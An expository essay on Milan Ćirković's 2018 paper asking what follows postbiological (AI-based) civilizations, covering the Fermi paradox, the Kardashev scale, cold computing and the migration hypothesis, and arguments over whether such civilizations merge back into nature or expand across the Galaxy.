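# Ćirković's "Post-postbiological evolution?": what might follow AI-based intelligence

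## What is postbiological evolution, and why ask what comes after it?

In *Post-postbiological evolution?* (*Futures*, 2018), the Serbian astronomer and philosopher Milan M. Ćirković asked whether a civilization of artificial or uploaded minds would be the last stage of evolution. He answered that in many scenarios it would not. The products of culture would merge back into the natural universe, understood more broadly, until no observer could tell the two apart. Ćirković thought this should change how we search for other civilizations.

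Postbiological evolution is change driven by technology and culture once intelligence no longer has a biological basis, as with artificial intelligence (AI) or human minds running on computers. Ćirković calls whatever comes next post-postbiological evolution. The question of what that might be grew out of a puzzle in astronomy. Planets much older than the Earth seem to be common, yet nobody has found a sign of intelligent life on them.

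### SETI and the Fermi paradox

In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), observers have looked since about 1960 for signals or other traces of technology from civilizations beyond Earth. They have found none so far.

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked over lunch where everybody was. The classical argument has two premises: there are no extraterrestrials in the Solar System, and they have had more than enough time to get here. Ćirković (2009) reviewed the literature in *Fermi's Paradox* and quantified the second premise. Estimates of the time needed to colonize the Galaxy range from one million to 100 million years, so even the slowest colonization would take less than a fortieth of the Earth's age of about 4.46 billion years.

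Interstellar travel may be too hard, which would explain why nobody has come here, but not why no telescope has picked up a large engineering project around another star. Robert Gray argued in 2015 that Fermi had doubted only whether such travel was feasible, and that the paradox was therefore neither Fermi's nor a paradox. Ćirković replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) that what Fermi meant over lunch is a matter for historians, and that the real problem, which he called the Great Silence, is much broader. Astronomers detect no activity, manifestation or trace of extraterrestrial civilizations anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. That does not fit with there being many civilizations with the capacities people usually ascribe to them. This broader problem matters for the 2018 paper because a civilization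 that blends into nature would leave nothing to detect, whether or not it travels.

The ages of planets make the problem worse. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver calculated in 2001 that the median age of Earth-like planets in the Galaxy is 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years, almost two billion years more than the Earth's. Ćirković reasoned that if the Earth is typical, the average civilization should be ahead of us by a similar margin.

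That "if" is one of several premises that people tend to leave unstated. Ćirković's 2009 review lists five, and two of them will matter for his later thesis. Copernicanism is the assumption that neither the Earth nor we as observers are special. Non-exclusivity is the rule that we should prefer explanations that need fewer independent causes. For example, nuclear war could explain the silence only if every civilization separately destroyed itself, which Ćirković counted as a major weakness of that solution. The same rule applies to any claim about what advanced civilizations generally become, including his own.

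In 2009, Ćirković used "advanced technological civilization" to mean a community of intelligent beings able to manipulate matter and energy on a large scale. He thought a precise definition was impossible, but named two likely properties. Such a civilization would be immune to natural hazards like asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and its industry and computing would in principle be detectable from interstellar distances. The 2018 paper no longer treats detectability as a mark of being advanced.

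### The Kardashev scale

SETI researchers commonly rank the civilizations they might find by energy, on a scale that the Russian astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. In his wording a Type I civilization stands close to the technological level of the Earth at that time and uses about 4×10¹⁹ erg per second. Type II harnesses the output of its star, about 4×10³³ erg per second, and Type III has the energy of its galaxy, about 4×10⁴⁴. Most later authors read Type I as a civilization that commands the energy of its planet. The astronomer Carl Sagan added fractions, which amount to the formula

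K = 1 + (1/10) log₁₀(P / 10¹⁶ watts),

where P is the power a civilization uses. As Ćirković worked out in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016), humanity's 1.77×10¹³ watts put it at about 0.72 in 2012. The two definitions of Type I do not really match. Kardashev's own figure converts to only 4×10¹² watts, so by his reckoning we have already passed it.

Ćirković suspected that the Kardashev scale has lasted because it ranks civilizations by how easily we could detect them. The standard example is a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star and collects its light. Because energy cannot be destroyed, the sphere re-emits the star's visible and ultraviolet light as infrared, which an infrared telescope might detect. Hiding becomes very hard at the top of the scale. Ćirković thought that only an extremely contrived story could produce a stealthy Type III civilization, and he was fairly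 confident that the Milky Way had never contained one, stealthy or not.

However, the scale measures only energy use. A civilization that grew more intelligent without using more power would not move up the scale, and this case no longer seems far-fetched once one takes machine intelligence seriously.

### Steven Dick's postbiological universe

The idea that most aliens may be machines dates back to at least 1966, when Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued that a biological society which builds highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their control. But Sagan and Iosif Shklovskii published a more exciting book on extraterrestrial life that same year, and SETI continued to focus on biological aliens for decades. The historian of science Steven J. Dick made the full case for machine intelligence in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003). He defined a postbiological universe as one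 in which most intelligent life has gone beyond flesh and blood, though some biological intelligence, such as ours, may remain.

Dick first estimated how old other civilizations could be. He took the universe to be 13.7 billion years old and assumed that Sun-like stars with rocky planets existed after about a billion years. If intelligence then takes another five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the first civilizations could have appeared seven and a half billion years ago, and those in our own Galaxy four to five billion years ago. The estimates he collected from other astronomers range from 1.7 billion to 8 billion years. That range mixes a median with maxima, but this doesn't affect his argument, because the later steps require only thousands of years.

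How old a civilization can get depends on how long it survives. Our only example is our own, which has had radio technology for about a century. Dick noted that an impact serious enough to bring down civilization might occur every 300,000 years, and a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions of years. A civilization might last anywhere from 100 years to tens of millions if it could not overcome such disasters, and billions if it could or if it had moved a self-sufficient part of itself into space.

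The third step is that culture changes faster than biology. Dick wrote that the human brain has kept the same capacity for 100,000 years while culture has changed radically, and that cultural evolution is already overtaking natural selection. Over any long period, culture therefore determines what a civilization becomes.

Dick proposed what he called the Intelligence Principle, which holds that cultural evolution is driven mainly by the effort to keep, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He reasoned that knowledge brings a competitive advantage, so a society that declines to become more intelligent does so at its own peril. The structure of the brain limits how far genetic engineering can raise intelligence. The principle therefore leads to AI, which has no such limit.

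From this Dick drew up a timetable, counting from the start of the computer age. Civilizations younger than 100 years are biological, those between 100 and 1,000 years are hybrids of organism and machine, and those older than 1,000 years are almost certainly postbiological. If civilizations exist for a billion years and are biological for only a thousand of them, one in a million is still biological.

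Much of this is assumption, as Dick mostly admitted. He assumed, as ordinary SETI does, that other intelligence exists. He accepted the "strong AI" position that people can build machines functionally equivalent to the human mind, which was much disputed in 2003. He conceded that no theory of cultural evolution was widely accepted, even for Earth, so he could only extrapolate current trends. The one-in-a-million figure depends entirely on civilizations lasting a billion years; if they typically lasted 10,000 years, the same arithmetic would leave one in ten biological.

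Dick adopted the Intelligence Principle rather than deriving it. The evidence for it comes from one species, and the argument from competition works only where there are competitors. It is hard to dispute that culture changes faster than genes, but much less certain that it moves towards ever more intelligence, and the conclusion depends on this second claim.

### A seventh megatrajectory

Dick suggested that his postbiological universe might solve the Fermi paradox, because the psychology of biological beings would no longer dominate it. In the mid-2000s, Ćirković and Robert Bradbury took up this suggestion in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* and treated postbiological evolution as part of the history of life.

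They borrowed the frame from paleontology. Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach, in *Directionality in the history of life* (2000), had divided that history into six major stages, or "megatrajectories":

1. from the origin of life to the last common ancestor of everything now living
2. the metabolic diversification of bacteria and archaea
3. the evolution of eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus
4. multicellular life
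5. the invasion of the land
6. technological intelligence

Each stage depends on the earlier ones and introduced new kinds of entity that gather resources in new ways. Knoll and Bambach thought the sequence might hold, to varying degrees, wherever life has arisen.

Ćirković and Bradbury proposed postbiological evolution as a possible seventh stage. It would begin with AI at least equal to biological intelligence, together with a few technologies of comparable impact, such as assembling objects molecule by molecule or lifting matter off stars. Biology need not be abandoned altogether, but Darwinian selection would give way to an intentional, "quasi-Lamarckian" process, in which a civilization acquires new features on purpose and passes them on directly. This seventh stage is a forecast that rests on the same premises as Dick's, unlike the six earlier stages, which Knoll and Bambach drew from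 the record of life on Earth.

They did add some physics. Suppose that an advanced civilization wants above all to process information efficiently. The most information it can process, in bits, with an amount of energy E at temperature T is

I = E / (k T ln 2),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halve the temperature and the same energy buys twice the computation. Ćirković and Bradbury inferred that such civilizations would tend to migrate to the cold outskirts of the Galaxy and stay compact, a picture that returns in *Against the Empire* (2008) as the contrast between an expanding "empire-state" and an optimizing "city-state".

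They listed eight premises and called the one about efficient information processing the most controversial. They defended it by arguing that a civilization devoted to pleasure and one devoted to great accomplishments would both want as much computing capacity as they could get. This is better than Dick's argument in one respect, because it doesn't assume competitors, only that computation serves nearly any goal. But it doesn't account for a civilization that already has all the computing capacity it wants.

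In 2017 Ćirković brought the subject into bioethics with an article on enhancing a whole civilization. Bioethicists had long debated human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's abilities beyond the normal range, but had paid far less attention to its possible effects on the planet, on later generations or on a cosmic scale. Ćirković took up those effects and asked how far enhancement could go. Because a postbiological civilization is one possible result of human enhancement, the subject now concerned our own future as well as aliens.

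### Is the postbiological stage final?

By 2018, as Ćirković observed, talk of postbiological evolution had become commonplace in futures studies, bioethics and cognitive science, and had even reached economics. Writers had described several routes into it. One is uploading, which means scanning a brain, transferring the mind to a computer and running it as software. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to do this willingly. Another is cyborgization, the gradual merging of bodies with machines. A third is a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. These accounts all describe how a civilization becomes postbiological, but Ćirković complained that little thought had gone into whether that state is final.

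He was nearly right. Dick had written a paragraph on the question, reasoning that nothing in the universe stands still. He mentioned the biophysicist Harold Morowitz's suggestion that "spirit" might emerge after AI, and a novel by Arthur C. Clarke in which humans and other civilizations build a pure disembodied mind. Beyond that, he said only that the ultimate entities might have something like the attributes of gods. Ćirković and Bradbury had also allowed, in a parenthesis, that advanced civilizations might belong to a megatrajectory higher than the seventh. These were passing remarks, and none came with an argument about what the next stage would be like.

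Yet Dick's own numbers are a strong reason to ask what comes after postbiological evolution. If a thousand years of culture are enough to replace biology, a billion-year-old civilization has been postbiological for all but the first millionth of its history. It would be odd if it had not gone through another change as large since then.

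## Why would an advanced culture merge back into nature?

In the abstract of the 2018 paper, Ćirković described a "reverse trend" in which culture, having left biology behind, reintegrates with the "(astro)biological universe". He expected this in a "sufficiently broad subset" of postbiological scenarios, and added that only a few radical speculations on the subject are possible.

Ćirković's claim that the postbiological stage need not be final is the easier part of his thesis, and others have argued for something similar. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, reasoned that an unlimited intellect with immortality, boundless memory and perfect communion with other minds would not need a technological civilization. But a mind can stop using technology without merging with nature. That merging is the bold part of Ćirković's thesis,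 and in the abstract he offered only an image for it, the expanding Klein bottle.

### The Klein bottle

A Klein bottle is a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. You can make one from a stretchy rectangle by joining two opposite sides to form a tube, then pushing one end of the tube through its wall and joining it to the other end from within. (In four dimensions, you can do this without piercing the wall.) If you just bent the tube round and joined its ends, you would get the surface of a doughnut, which does have an inside. A Klein bottle has only one side and no edge, so an ant on it could walk from any spot to the far side of that spot.

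Ćirković called the expanding Klein bottle a symbolic image of post-postbiological evolution. The bottle's neck probably stands for culture and its body for nature. The neck grows out of the body and seems to lead away from it, but it curves back and turns out to be part of the same surface. The expansion would then mean that nature has grown to include thinking machines and whatever they have built. On this reading, Ćirković was not predicting that civilizations return to life without technology.

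The image helps explain what reintegration would be, but it is no reason to expect it. A tube can just as well close into a doughnut or keep growing and never close, and the geometry doesn't favor one of these outcomes for civilizations.

### Schroeder and Lem

The Canadian science fiction writer Karl Schroeder had reached much the same conclusion seven years earlier, and he did name a cause, the pursuit of efficiency. Arthur C. Clarke had written that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. In *The Deepening Paradox*, Schroeder (2011) replaced "magic" with "Nature". He expected engineers to keep improving efficiency until machines came close to thermodynamic equilibrium with their surroundings and the economy became an ecology that wasted nothing. SETI, he wrote, is "essentially a search for technological waste products", such as stray heat, light and radio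 signals, so it would not detect a civilization that produced no waste.

A civilization could not merge into nature completely, because any working machine gives off heat, and a machine in complete equilibrium with its surroundings has stopped. More plausibly, it could become inconspicuous by limiting itself to the energy its planet receives. A planet absorbs starlight and radiates the same amount of energy back into space. A civilization that lived on this flow, as a forest does, would add almost nothing to the heat its planet gives off, while one that burned nuclear fuel or captured starlight from beyond its planet would add a lot. So even an efficient civilization would stay inconspicuous only if it stopped wanting more energy. Schroeder did not explain why it would, and Ćirković and Bradbury had assumed that advanced civilizations would want as much computing capacity as they could get.

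Ćirković's other forerunner is the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. In an essay for Lem's centenary, Ćirković (2021) singled out *His Master's Voice* (1968), in which scientists discover a neutrino signal that repeats every 416 hours. They never find out whether it is a message or an ordinary astrophysical process. The signal encourages the complex chemistry on which life depends, so the scientists wonder whether it helped life begin on Earth. If it is artificial, it may have been part of how nature works here for billions of years. Ćirković praised Lem for going "one step beyond in strangeness", but in that essay he did not credit Lem with the idea that culture merges back into nature.

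Lem's *Solaris* (1961), in which a single ocean covers an alien planet and behaves like a mind, comes closer. In *Gaia as Solaris* (2022), Ćirković and his co-authors used the ocean as a model for a biosphere so tightly integrated that it promptly filters out disruptive species such as ours. *Gaia as Solaris* explores the premise that such biospheres are typical and Earth's is an exception. It also calls it "at least conceivable" that biological and cultural evolution both end in a similar state of extreme integration. This differs from Ćirković's 2018 claim, because a planet could reach that state through biological evolution without ever having had a technological culture to reintegrate.

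### Why growth might stop

A culture that keeps growing will have trouble blending into its surroundings, so the more detailed arguments begin with an end to growth. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, proposed that no intelligent civilization can sustain exponential growth. Consumption cannot exceed supply forever, and supply is limited because the Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate. Human populations that grow exponentially often, perhaps always, do so unsustainably. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, do not grow exponentially and are no less intelligent. Extraterrestrial civilizations may therefore have collapsed or grown too slowly to have reached us.

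Simple arithmetic supports Haqq-Misra and Baum's claim that exponential growth cannot last. If humanity's power use grew by 1 percent a year from its 2012 level, it would equal the output of the Sun in about 3,100 years and that of the whole Galaxy in about 5,600. Light needs some 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so nobody could gather its energy in that time. But slower growth can still fill a galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum quoted the astrophysicist Michael Hart's estimate that settlers whose frontier advanced at a tenth of the speed of light would cross most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. The space behind such a frontier grows at most with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run. The frontier also keeps adding new resources, so the argument from a finite Earth does not rule out this kind of expansion.

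Their proposal does not include merging with nature. They thought slow-growing civilizations could still broadcast, send out probes and even settle other planets. They recommended searching the Solar System for alien probes, which would be futile if the probes were indistinguishable from rocks.

Ćirković rejected the Sustainability Solution. In *The Great Silence*, a book from the same year as the reintegration paper, he argued that projects like Dyson spheres are a better path to sustainability than giving up exponential growth, as the philosopher Lukáš Likavčan noted in *The Grass of the Universe* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the reintegration thesis, because a Dyson sphere would be very conspicuous. The two views are compatible only if civilizations later abandon such projects, or if those that build them fall outside the "subset" that reintegrates.

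### Burnout and awakening

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, gave a more exact reason for growth to stop. They started from research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use all rise faster than population. If N is the population, these quantities grow roughly as N^β, with β around 1.2. The population then follows the equation

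dN/dt = (Y₀/E) N^β − (R/E) N,

where Y₀N^β is the flow of resources, R is what it takes to maintain one person and E is what it takes to add one. If β is greater than 1, population and the demand for resources head towards infinity in a finite time. Wong and Bartlett called this a singularity, in a different sense from the technological one. In practice, a city either collapses or finds an innovation that restarts the curve. Each restart buys less time than the last, because the interval before the next crisis is proportional to 1/N^(β−1). At β = 1.2, a population ten times as large has about 37 percent less time.

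Wong and Bartlett conjectured that the internet is turning our civilization into one global city that obeys the same law. Sooner or later a crisis would arrive before anyone had found the next innovation, and the civilization would collapse or regress, which they called asymptotic burnout. Machines could make this worse, because people can absorb only so much information, while machines that deal with one another have no such limit and might push β higher. They calculated that if β exceeds 2, the intervals between innovations shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite time, which gives the civilization a hard deadline. If they are right, a postbiological civilization would be in more danger than a biological one.

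A civilization escapes through what Wong and Bartlett called a homeostatic awakening. It recognizes where it is heading early enough to reorganize itself and stay stable, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. They saw small precedents in the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling and the reduction of the world's nuclear arsenal from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000. They also speculated that a civilization could get there without anyone choosing to, by turning inward as virtual spaces take up most of people's attention.

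The law for cities may not apply to whole civilizations. In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) objected that a pattern at one level often fails at another. The pattern varies even among cities. In India, crime rises more slowly than population, with an average β of 0.87. They also argued that the fall of Babylon or of the western Roman Empire was a local collapse, after which successor states reorganized what was left. Governments can learn from such cases and act before a crisis. Jackson and Criado-Perez did not think they had refuted the model, and said they needed only a non-negligible chance that some civilizations keep growing. Wong and Bartlett had listed the step from cities to a global civilization as an assumption and acknowledged that their hypothesis had no evidence yet.

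Even if the hypothesis is right, a stable civilization need not merge back into nature. It could hold its population and energy use steady for a million years and still have cities, roads and radio. Wong and Bartlett thought that awakened civilizations might be difficult or impossible to detect, and noted that this would agree with Schroeder's dictum. But they left open the possibility that astronomers could find one by its technosignatures, the observable signs of technology.

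### Folding back into the biosphere

Likavčan went further and argued for the merger itself. He used Peter Haff's term "technosphere" for the planet-wide network of technology, and reasoned that a new planetary layer lasts only if it can coexist with the older ones, both in what it takes from them and in the waste it releases into them. When cyanobacteria began to produce oxygen by photosynthesis, they poisoned much of the existing life. Our technosphere may be doing something similar with carbon dioxide. To last, it would have to become a way for the biosphere to sense and regulate itself.

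Likavčan then drew on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He inferred that a technosphere that regulated the biosphere well would model it so faithfully that the two became essentially indistinguishable, and wrote that "successful technospheres fold back into biospheres". He offered this only as a speculative corollary of the Sustainability Solution, which still needed theoretical support and possibly evidence.

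The appeal to the theorem is the weakest step. Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean a mapping in which the best regulator, if it is also as simple as possible, has one fixed response to each state of the system. The regulator need not look like the system or consist of the same materials. A thermostat regulates a room without resembling one, and a technosphere could regulate a biosphere using conspicuous computers.

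The cyanobacteria are also a poor precedent for technology that adapts to nature, because the rest of life had to adapt to them or retreat to places without oxygen. Nature and technology might likewise converge because technology remakes nature. *A World of Views* (2014) describes the postbiological stage in similar terms, as mainly a blurring of the natural and the artificial in which technology shapes living things more than natural evolution does. If so, the blurring is already part of the postbiological stage and cannot define what comes after it.

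Likavčan's mechanism also requires a living planet. The compact civilizations that Ćirković and Bradbury placed in the cold outskirts of the Galaxy may not have one, and nature there would be dust, ice and faint starlight. The closest thing to a mechanism for these civilizations is the advantage of keeping computers cold. Ćirković and Bradbury used the temperatures of interstellar dust grains to estimate how cold a large computer could be at different distances from the center of the Galaxy. A computer near that limit would be hard to distinguish from the dust, but it would not have merged into nature.

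### What would count as merging?

Ćirković listed "philosophical naturalism" among the paper's keywords. For a naturalist, everything that exists belongs to nature, so a laptop is as natural as a beaver's dam. If this is the wider sense of nature he had in mind, every culture is already part of nature by definition, so reintegration can't be a trend.

*The Long L*, an essay from Antikythera, a research program on technology and philosophy, runs into this problem. It concludes that the words "natural" and "artificial" become almost meaningless, and that there are "just biosignatures all the way up", where a biosignature is any observable sign of life. Yet the essay also distinguishes technospheres that come to match their biosphere from those that burn out. That distinction requires some difference between a technosphere and a biosphere, whatever one calls it.

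Reintegration becomes a factual claim once there is an independent way to measure the difference between natural and artificial. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) proposes criteria for telling them apart, drawing on thermodynamics and the theory of living systems. Researchers could use such criteria to test whether a civilization's products become more like their unbuilt surroundings over time.

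"Indistinguishable" is also ambiguous. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) pointed out that the typical English countryside is entirely an artifact that people made out of bogs and swamps. A visitor may mistake it for nature, but a historian with old maps would not. If culture had truly merged with nature, no test could tell them apart, even up close. An astronomer's failure to notice anything artificial is much weaker evidence of a merger, because a civilization that was merely small, cold or well hidden would look the same from a distance.

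In Ćirković's abstract, "reintegration" suggests a real merger with nature, while "indistinguishable" may mean only that observers cannot tell the difference. Schroeder's argument needs only the second, weaker meaning, since he was explaining why we see nobody. Likavčan admitted that his own claim "oscillates" between a statement about what technology is and one about how useful the concept of a technosphere is. The weaker meaning is enough to affect SETI, but a new stage of evolution requires a real merger. Better instruments can also reveal a culture that was merely unrecognizable. As Ćirković noted about *His Master's Voice*, the source of the signal had been there for a billion years or more before anyone built a detector that could register it.

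### How broad is the "subset"?

Nobody has a complete list of postbiological scenarios or a way to weigh them, so there is no obvious way to judge what counts as "sufficiently broad". Ćirković and Bradbury expected postbiological evolution to be at least as diverse as biological evolution, and probably far more so, which makes it harder to say what most postbiological cultures would do.

The share of advanced civilizations that must merge with nature depends on what one wants to explain. If even a tenth did, astronomers would have a reason to rethink their searches. Explaining the Fermi paradox requires a far larger share. Suppose that the Galaxy has produced N advanced civilizations, that each merges with probability q independently of the others, and that we would see any that did not. The chance of seeing none is then q^N. With a thousand civilizations and q = 0.99, that chance is about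 1 in 23,000. For it to reach 50%, q would have to be about 0.9993.

Ćirković's own view of evolution raises a further problem for the idea of merging back into nature. In *The penalty of Adams* he stressed that new forms of life can appear without older ones going extinct. Bacteria, for example, had more niches to fill after complex cells appeared. By the same reasoning, part of a civilization could merge with nature while the rest went on building, and astronomers could still find the builders.

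## Would selection and the drive to expand outlast biology?

Reintegration is easier to believe if postbiological minds lose the urge to spread. Ćirković argued in 2008, ten years before the reintegration paper, that they would.

*Against the Empire* starts from what Ćirković saw as a contradiction in the views of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome basic human limits. Most of them explain human behavior by natural selection, and most expect our descendants to be uploads or robots, which would no longer evolve that way. Yet they also expect these descendants to colonize the Galaxy, an ambition he traced to natural selection. He called this "new means toward old ends".

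### The case against expansion

Organisms spread into every niche they can reach because those that did so in the past left more offspring. Ćirković inferred that the drive to expand comes from natural selection, not from life or intelligence itself. An uploaded mind has no genes to pass on and no genetic relatives to favor. It faces no rival species, and its kind needs no minimum population to avoid dying out. He argued that without these pressures, the biological reason for colonizing new territory disappears. He doubted that religious fervor or a feeling of moral superiority would replace it. He also expected molecular manufacturing to use resources so efficiently that no economic motive would remain.

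Ćirković then compared two models of an advanced civilization. An empire-state expands among the stars almost without limit, using up the resources of a large volume of space and adding to its population, which takes it towards Type III on the Kardashev scale. A city-state relies on the resources of its home planetary system, perhaps with materials shipped in from a few neighboring ones, and tries to use them more efficiently, above all for computation. It sets some of its limits voluntarily. Ćirković called both models oversimplified and expected real civilizations to mix them.

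A city-state could still learn a great deal about the Galaxy without settling other parts of it. Ćirković expected it to keep close watch with large instruments and tiny probes, much as ancient Greek cities kept scouts and agents abroad.

He also denied that a dying star would force its civilization to leave. Fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into usable energy, and he wrote that the gravitational field of the remnant holds at least ten times as much. This is true of neutron stars and black holes, but the Sun will become a white dwarf, whose gravitational field will hold energy equal to only about 0.02 percent of its mass. A civilization around a star like ours would get more energy by taking the star apart and fusing its hydrogen slowly.

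The paper also makes economic, ethical and political arguments against expansion. Under known physics, interstellar travel will always take a lot of resources, and conquering an inhabited system would take more than settling an empty one. Settlers would probably contaminate or replace any life they found. NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid even a remote chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa. A government that keeps a huge colonizing force might also turn it against its own citizens. These are good reasons to stay at home, but a civilization might expand anyway, as many human societies have done despite great harm to themselves and others.

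Ćirković admitted that his historical argument was the weakest. He counted no more than two dozen empires in history, against countless city-states with longer traditions, including those of ancient Greece and the pre-Incan Andes. But the count leaves out that a few empires absorbed a great many city-states. The Greek cities fell to Macedon and then to Rome, and we call those Andean societies "pre-Incan" because the Inca Empire later took over the region.

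### Delay, heat and the edge of the Galaxy

Ćirković's arguments from physics apply regardless of what anyone wants. Sending a message to the nearest star and getting a reply takes about eight and a half years. To a mind that thought a million times as fast as ours, the wait would feel like more than eight million years. Ćirković thought that delay, limited bandwidth and noise would make a civilization less efficient once it grew beyond some critical size. A single mind, or a society that needs close coordination, therefore has a reason to stay compact.

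It may also have a reason to move somewhere cold. Ćirković and Bradbury gave the name "migration hypothesis" to their 2006 prediction that advanced civilizations would head for the outskirts of the Galaxy. Their formula for computing capacity goes back to the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information costs at least kT ln 2 of energy. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is

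1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules.

At 30 K, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is a tenth of what it is at room temperature, so the same energy allows ten times as many erasures. The natural limit is about 2.7 K, the temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. At that temperature, a joule allows about 110 times as many erasures as at room temperature.

Starlight keeps objects in the Galaxy warmer than this limit, but it is fainter farther from the center. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which could damage a civilization's computers, also do less harm there. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expected civilizations to migrate outward until matter became too scarce, and to gather in a ring near the rim. Giant molecular clouds are also cold, about 10 K inside, but they form and disperse within about a million years. The outer Galaxy has fewer heavy elements,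 but a civilization could make its own by fusing hydrogen, and keep the energy that stars would have wasted. If the civilization traveled as stored data, the journey could be slow and use few resources. Ćirković and Bradbury thought the gain in efficiency would soon make up for the resources used.

However, their own figures suggest that the gain from going all the way to the rim is small. They put the energy density of starlight near the Sun at 7×10⁻¹³ erg per cubic centimeter, and that of the background radiation at 4×10⁻¹³. A large black object far from any star would absorb both and settle at about 3.5 K. (Dust grains stay warmer because they are too small to radiate heat well.) Moving such an object out of the Galaxy would reduce the energy needed to erase a bit by only about a fifth. Nearly all of the reduction comes from leaving the neighborhood of one's own star, which a civilization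 can do almost anywhere, so safety from supernovae is a better reason to go to the rim.

Cold computing also conflicts with staying compact. A surface at 30 K radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat as it would at 300 K. Each erasure needs a tenth as much energy, so a computer at 30 K can perform a thousandth as many erasures per second for every square meter of surface. To match its speed at 300 K, it would need a thousand times the area, which would bring back some of the delays. Computers that erase almost nothing would avoid most of this problem, but they would also gain less from the cold.

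A more serious problem for the city-state is that the same formula gives a reason to expand, because doubling the energy helps as much as halving the temperature. Once a civilization has cooled its computers to the background temperature, only more energy will help, and other stars have plenty. Communication delays would prevent distant stars from powering a single mind, but each star could support a separate one.

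### Selection without genes

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with Ćirković that the kind of natural selection Earth has seen for billions of years will end. In *Theories Of Unnatural Selection*, he predicted that our descendants will most likely be artificial and that random mutations in DNA will no longer shape them. He still expected "vast and rapid competition and selection". Competing firms would design and build these machines, drawing on ideas from many sources, and the designs that sold well would spread.

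Selection can occur without genes as long as things multiply, their copies inherit the differences among them, and those differences affect how fast they multiply. Digital minds could meet these conditions better than organisms do, because a computer can copy a file almost perfectly. Ćirković suggested that deliberate, Lamarckian inheritance might take over from natural selection. That would change where new features come from, but the ones that spread fastest would still become the most common.

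One of Ćirković's own examples, the uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, shows the difficulty. These minds need so few resources to copy themselves that they can send the copies to other galaxies. Ćirković pointed out that no biological imperative drives them to do this. But the fewer resources it takes to copy a mind and send it away, the fewer minds have to want to expand for expansion to happen.

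Hanson did not discuss space in *Theories Of Unnatural Selection*, but in an earlier passage quoted in *Against the Empire*, he argued that our descendants might be able to begin an explosive expansion to other stars and galaxies within about a million years. Selection strengthens this argument because it no longer matters what most civilizations prefer. Suppose that 999 out of a thousand civilizations stay at home forever, while the other founds colonies and doubles its number of settlements every 10,000 years. After 200,000 years, it has about a million settlements, or about 99.9 percent of all inhabited systems. At the density of stars near the Sun, its frontier could stay below 1 percent of the speed of light throughout. Ćirković wrote that the share of evolutionary paths that lead to galactic empires might be vanishingly small. Even if it is, most settlements could still belong to a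 civilization that followed one of those paths.

The same thing can happen within a civilization. If nearly everyone prefers to stay, the few who leave will be the ancestors of everyone who lives elsewhere, and their descendants will tend to inherit whatever made them leave.

Ćirković did respond to a related scenario of Hanson's, the "burning of cosmic commons", in which competing colonists exhaust resources and leave a growing region of used-up space behind them. He considered this outcome so bad as to be almost a *reductio ad absurdum* of expansion, and he expected civilizations to foresee it and commit early to another path. But an outcome that is bad for everyone can still happen, even if everyone foresees it, when each colonist who holds back only leaves more for the others. Fishing fleets have knowingly depleted fish stocks for this reason.

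### What each side must assume

The astrophysicists Mario Livio and Martin Rees took a view close to Ćirković's in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They argued that posthuman evolution will not involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", and that electronic civilizations might lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years. They gave no argument that selection would end, and Hanson disputes that it would. They also concluded that we will be unable to fathom such beings' motives, which makes it hard to predict that they will be contemplative. Even if machines need not expand, that does not solve the Fermi paradox, because one exception could fill the Galaxy.

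A civilization will stay at home for a billion years only if nobody in it ever wants to leave or something stops those who do. Perhaps nobody would want to leave if minds could fix their values permanently and copy them without error. Otherwise, the civilization needs either lasting coordination or what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agent powerful enough to enforce a ban on leaving on everyone. Either is easier to maintain in a city-state, because messages cross it quickly. But once a ship is several light-years away, the people at home learn what it is doing only years later, and that delay protects those aboard.

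A singleton also fits badly with Ćirković's political views. He thought global totalitarianism was the most persistent of the dangers that could still threaten an advanced civilization, and that empires were slightly more prone to it because of their armed forces. But a city-state that had to stop every would-be emigrant for a billion years would need powerful police, who could also threaten its citizens' freedom.

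Civilizations would also have to restrain one another. Ćirković mentioned a proposal that efficient city-states might contain any empire-builders nearby. This could work only if the city-states kept large forces far from home. Ćirković and Bradbury had doubted that policing the Galaxy would ever be worth the effort, although they were thinking of protection against supernovae and gamma-ray bursts.

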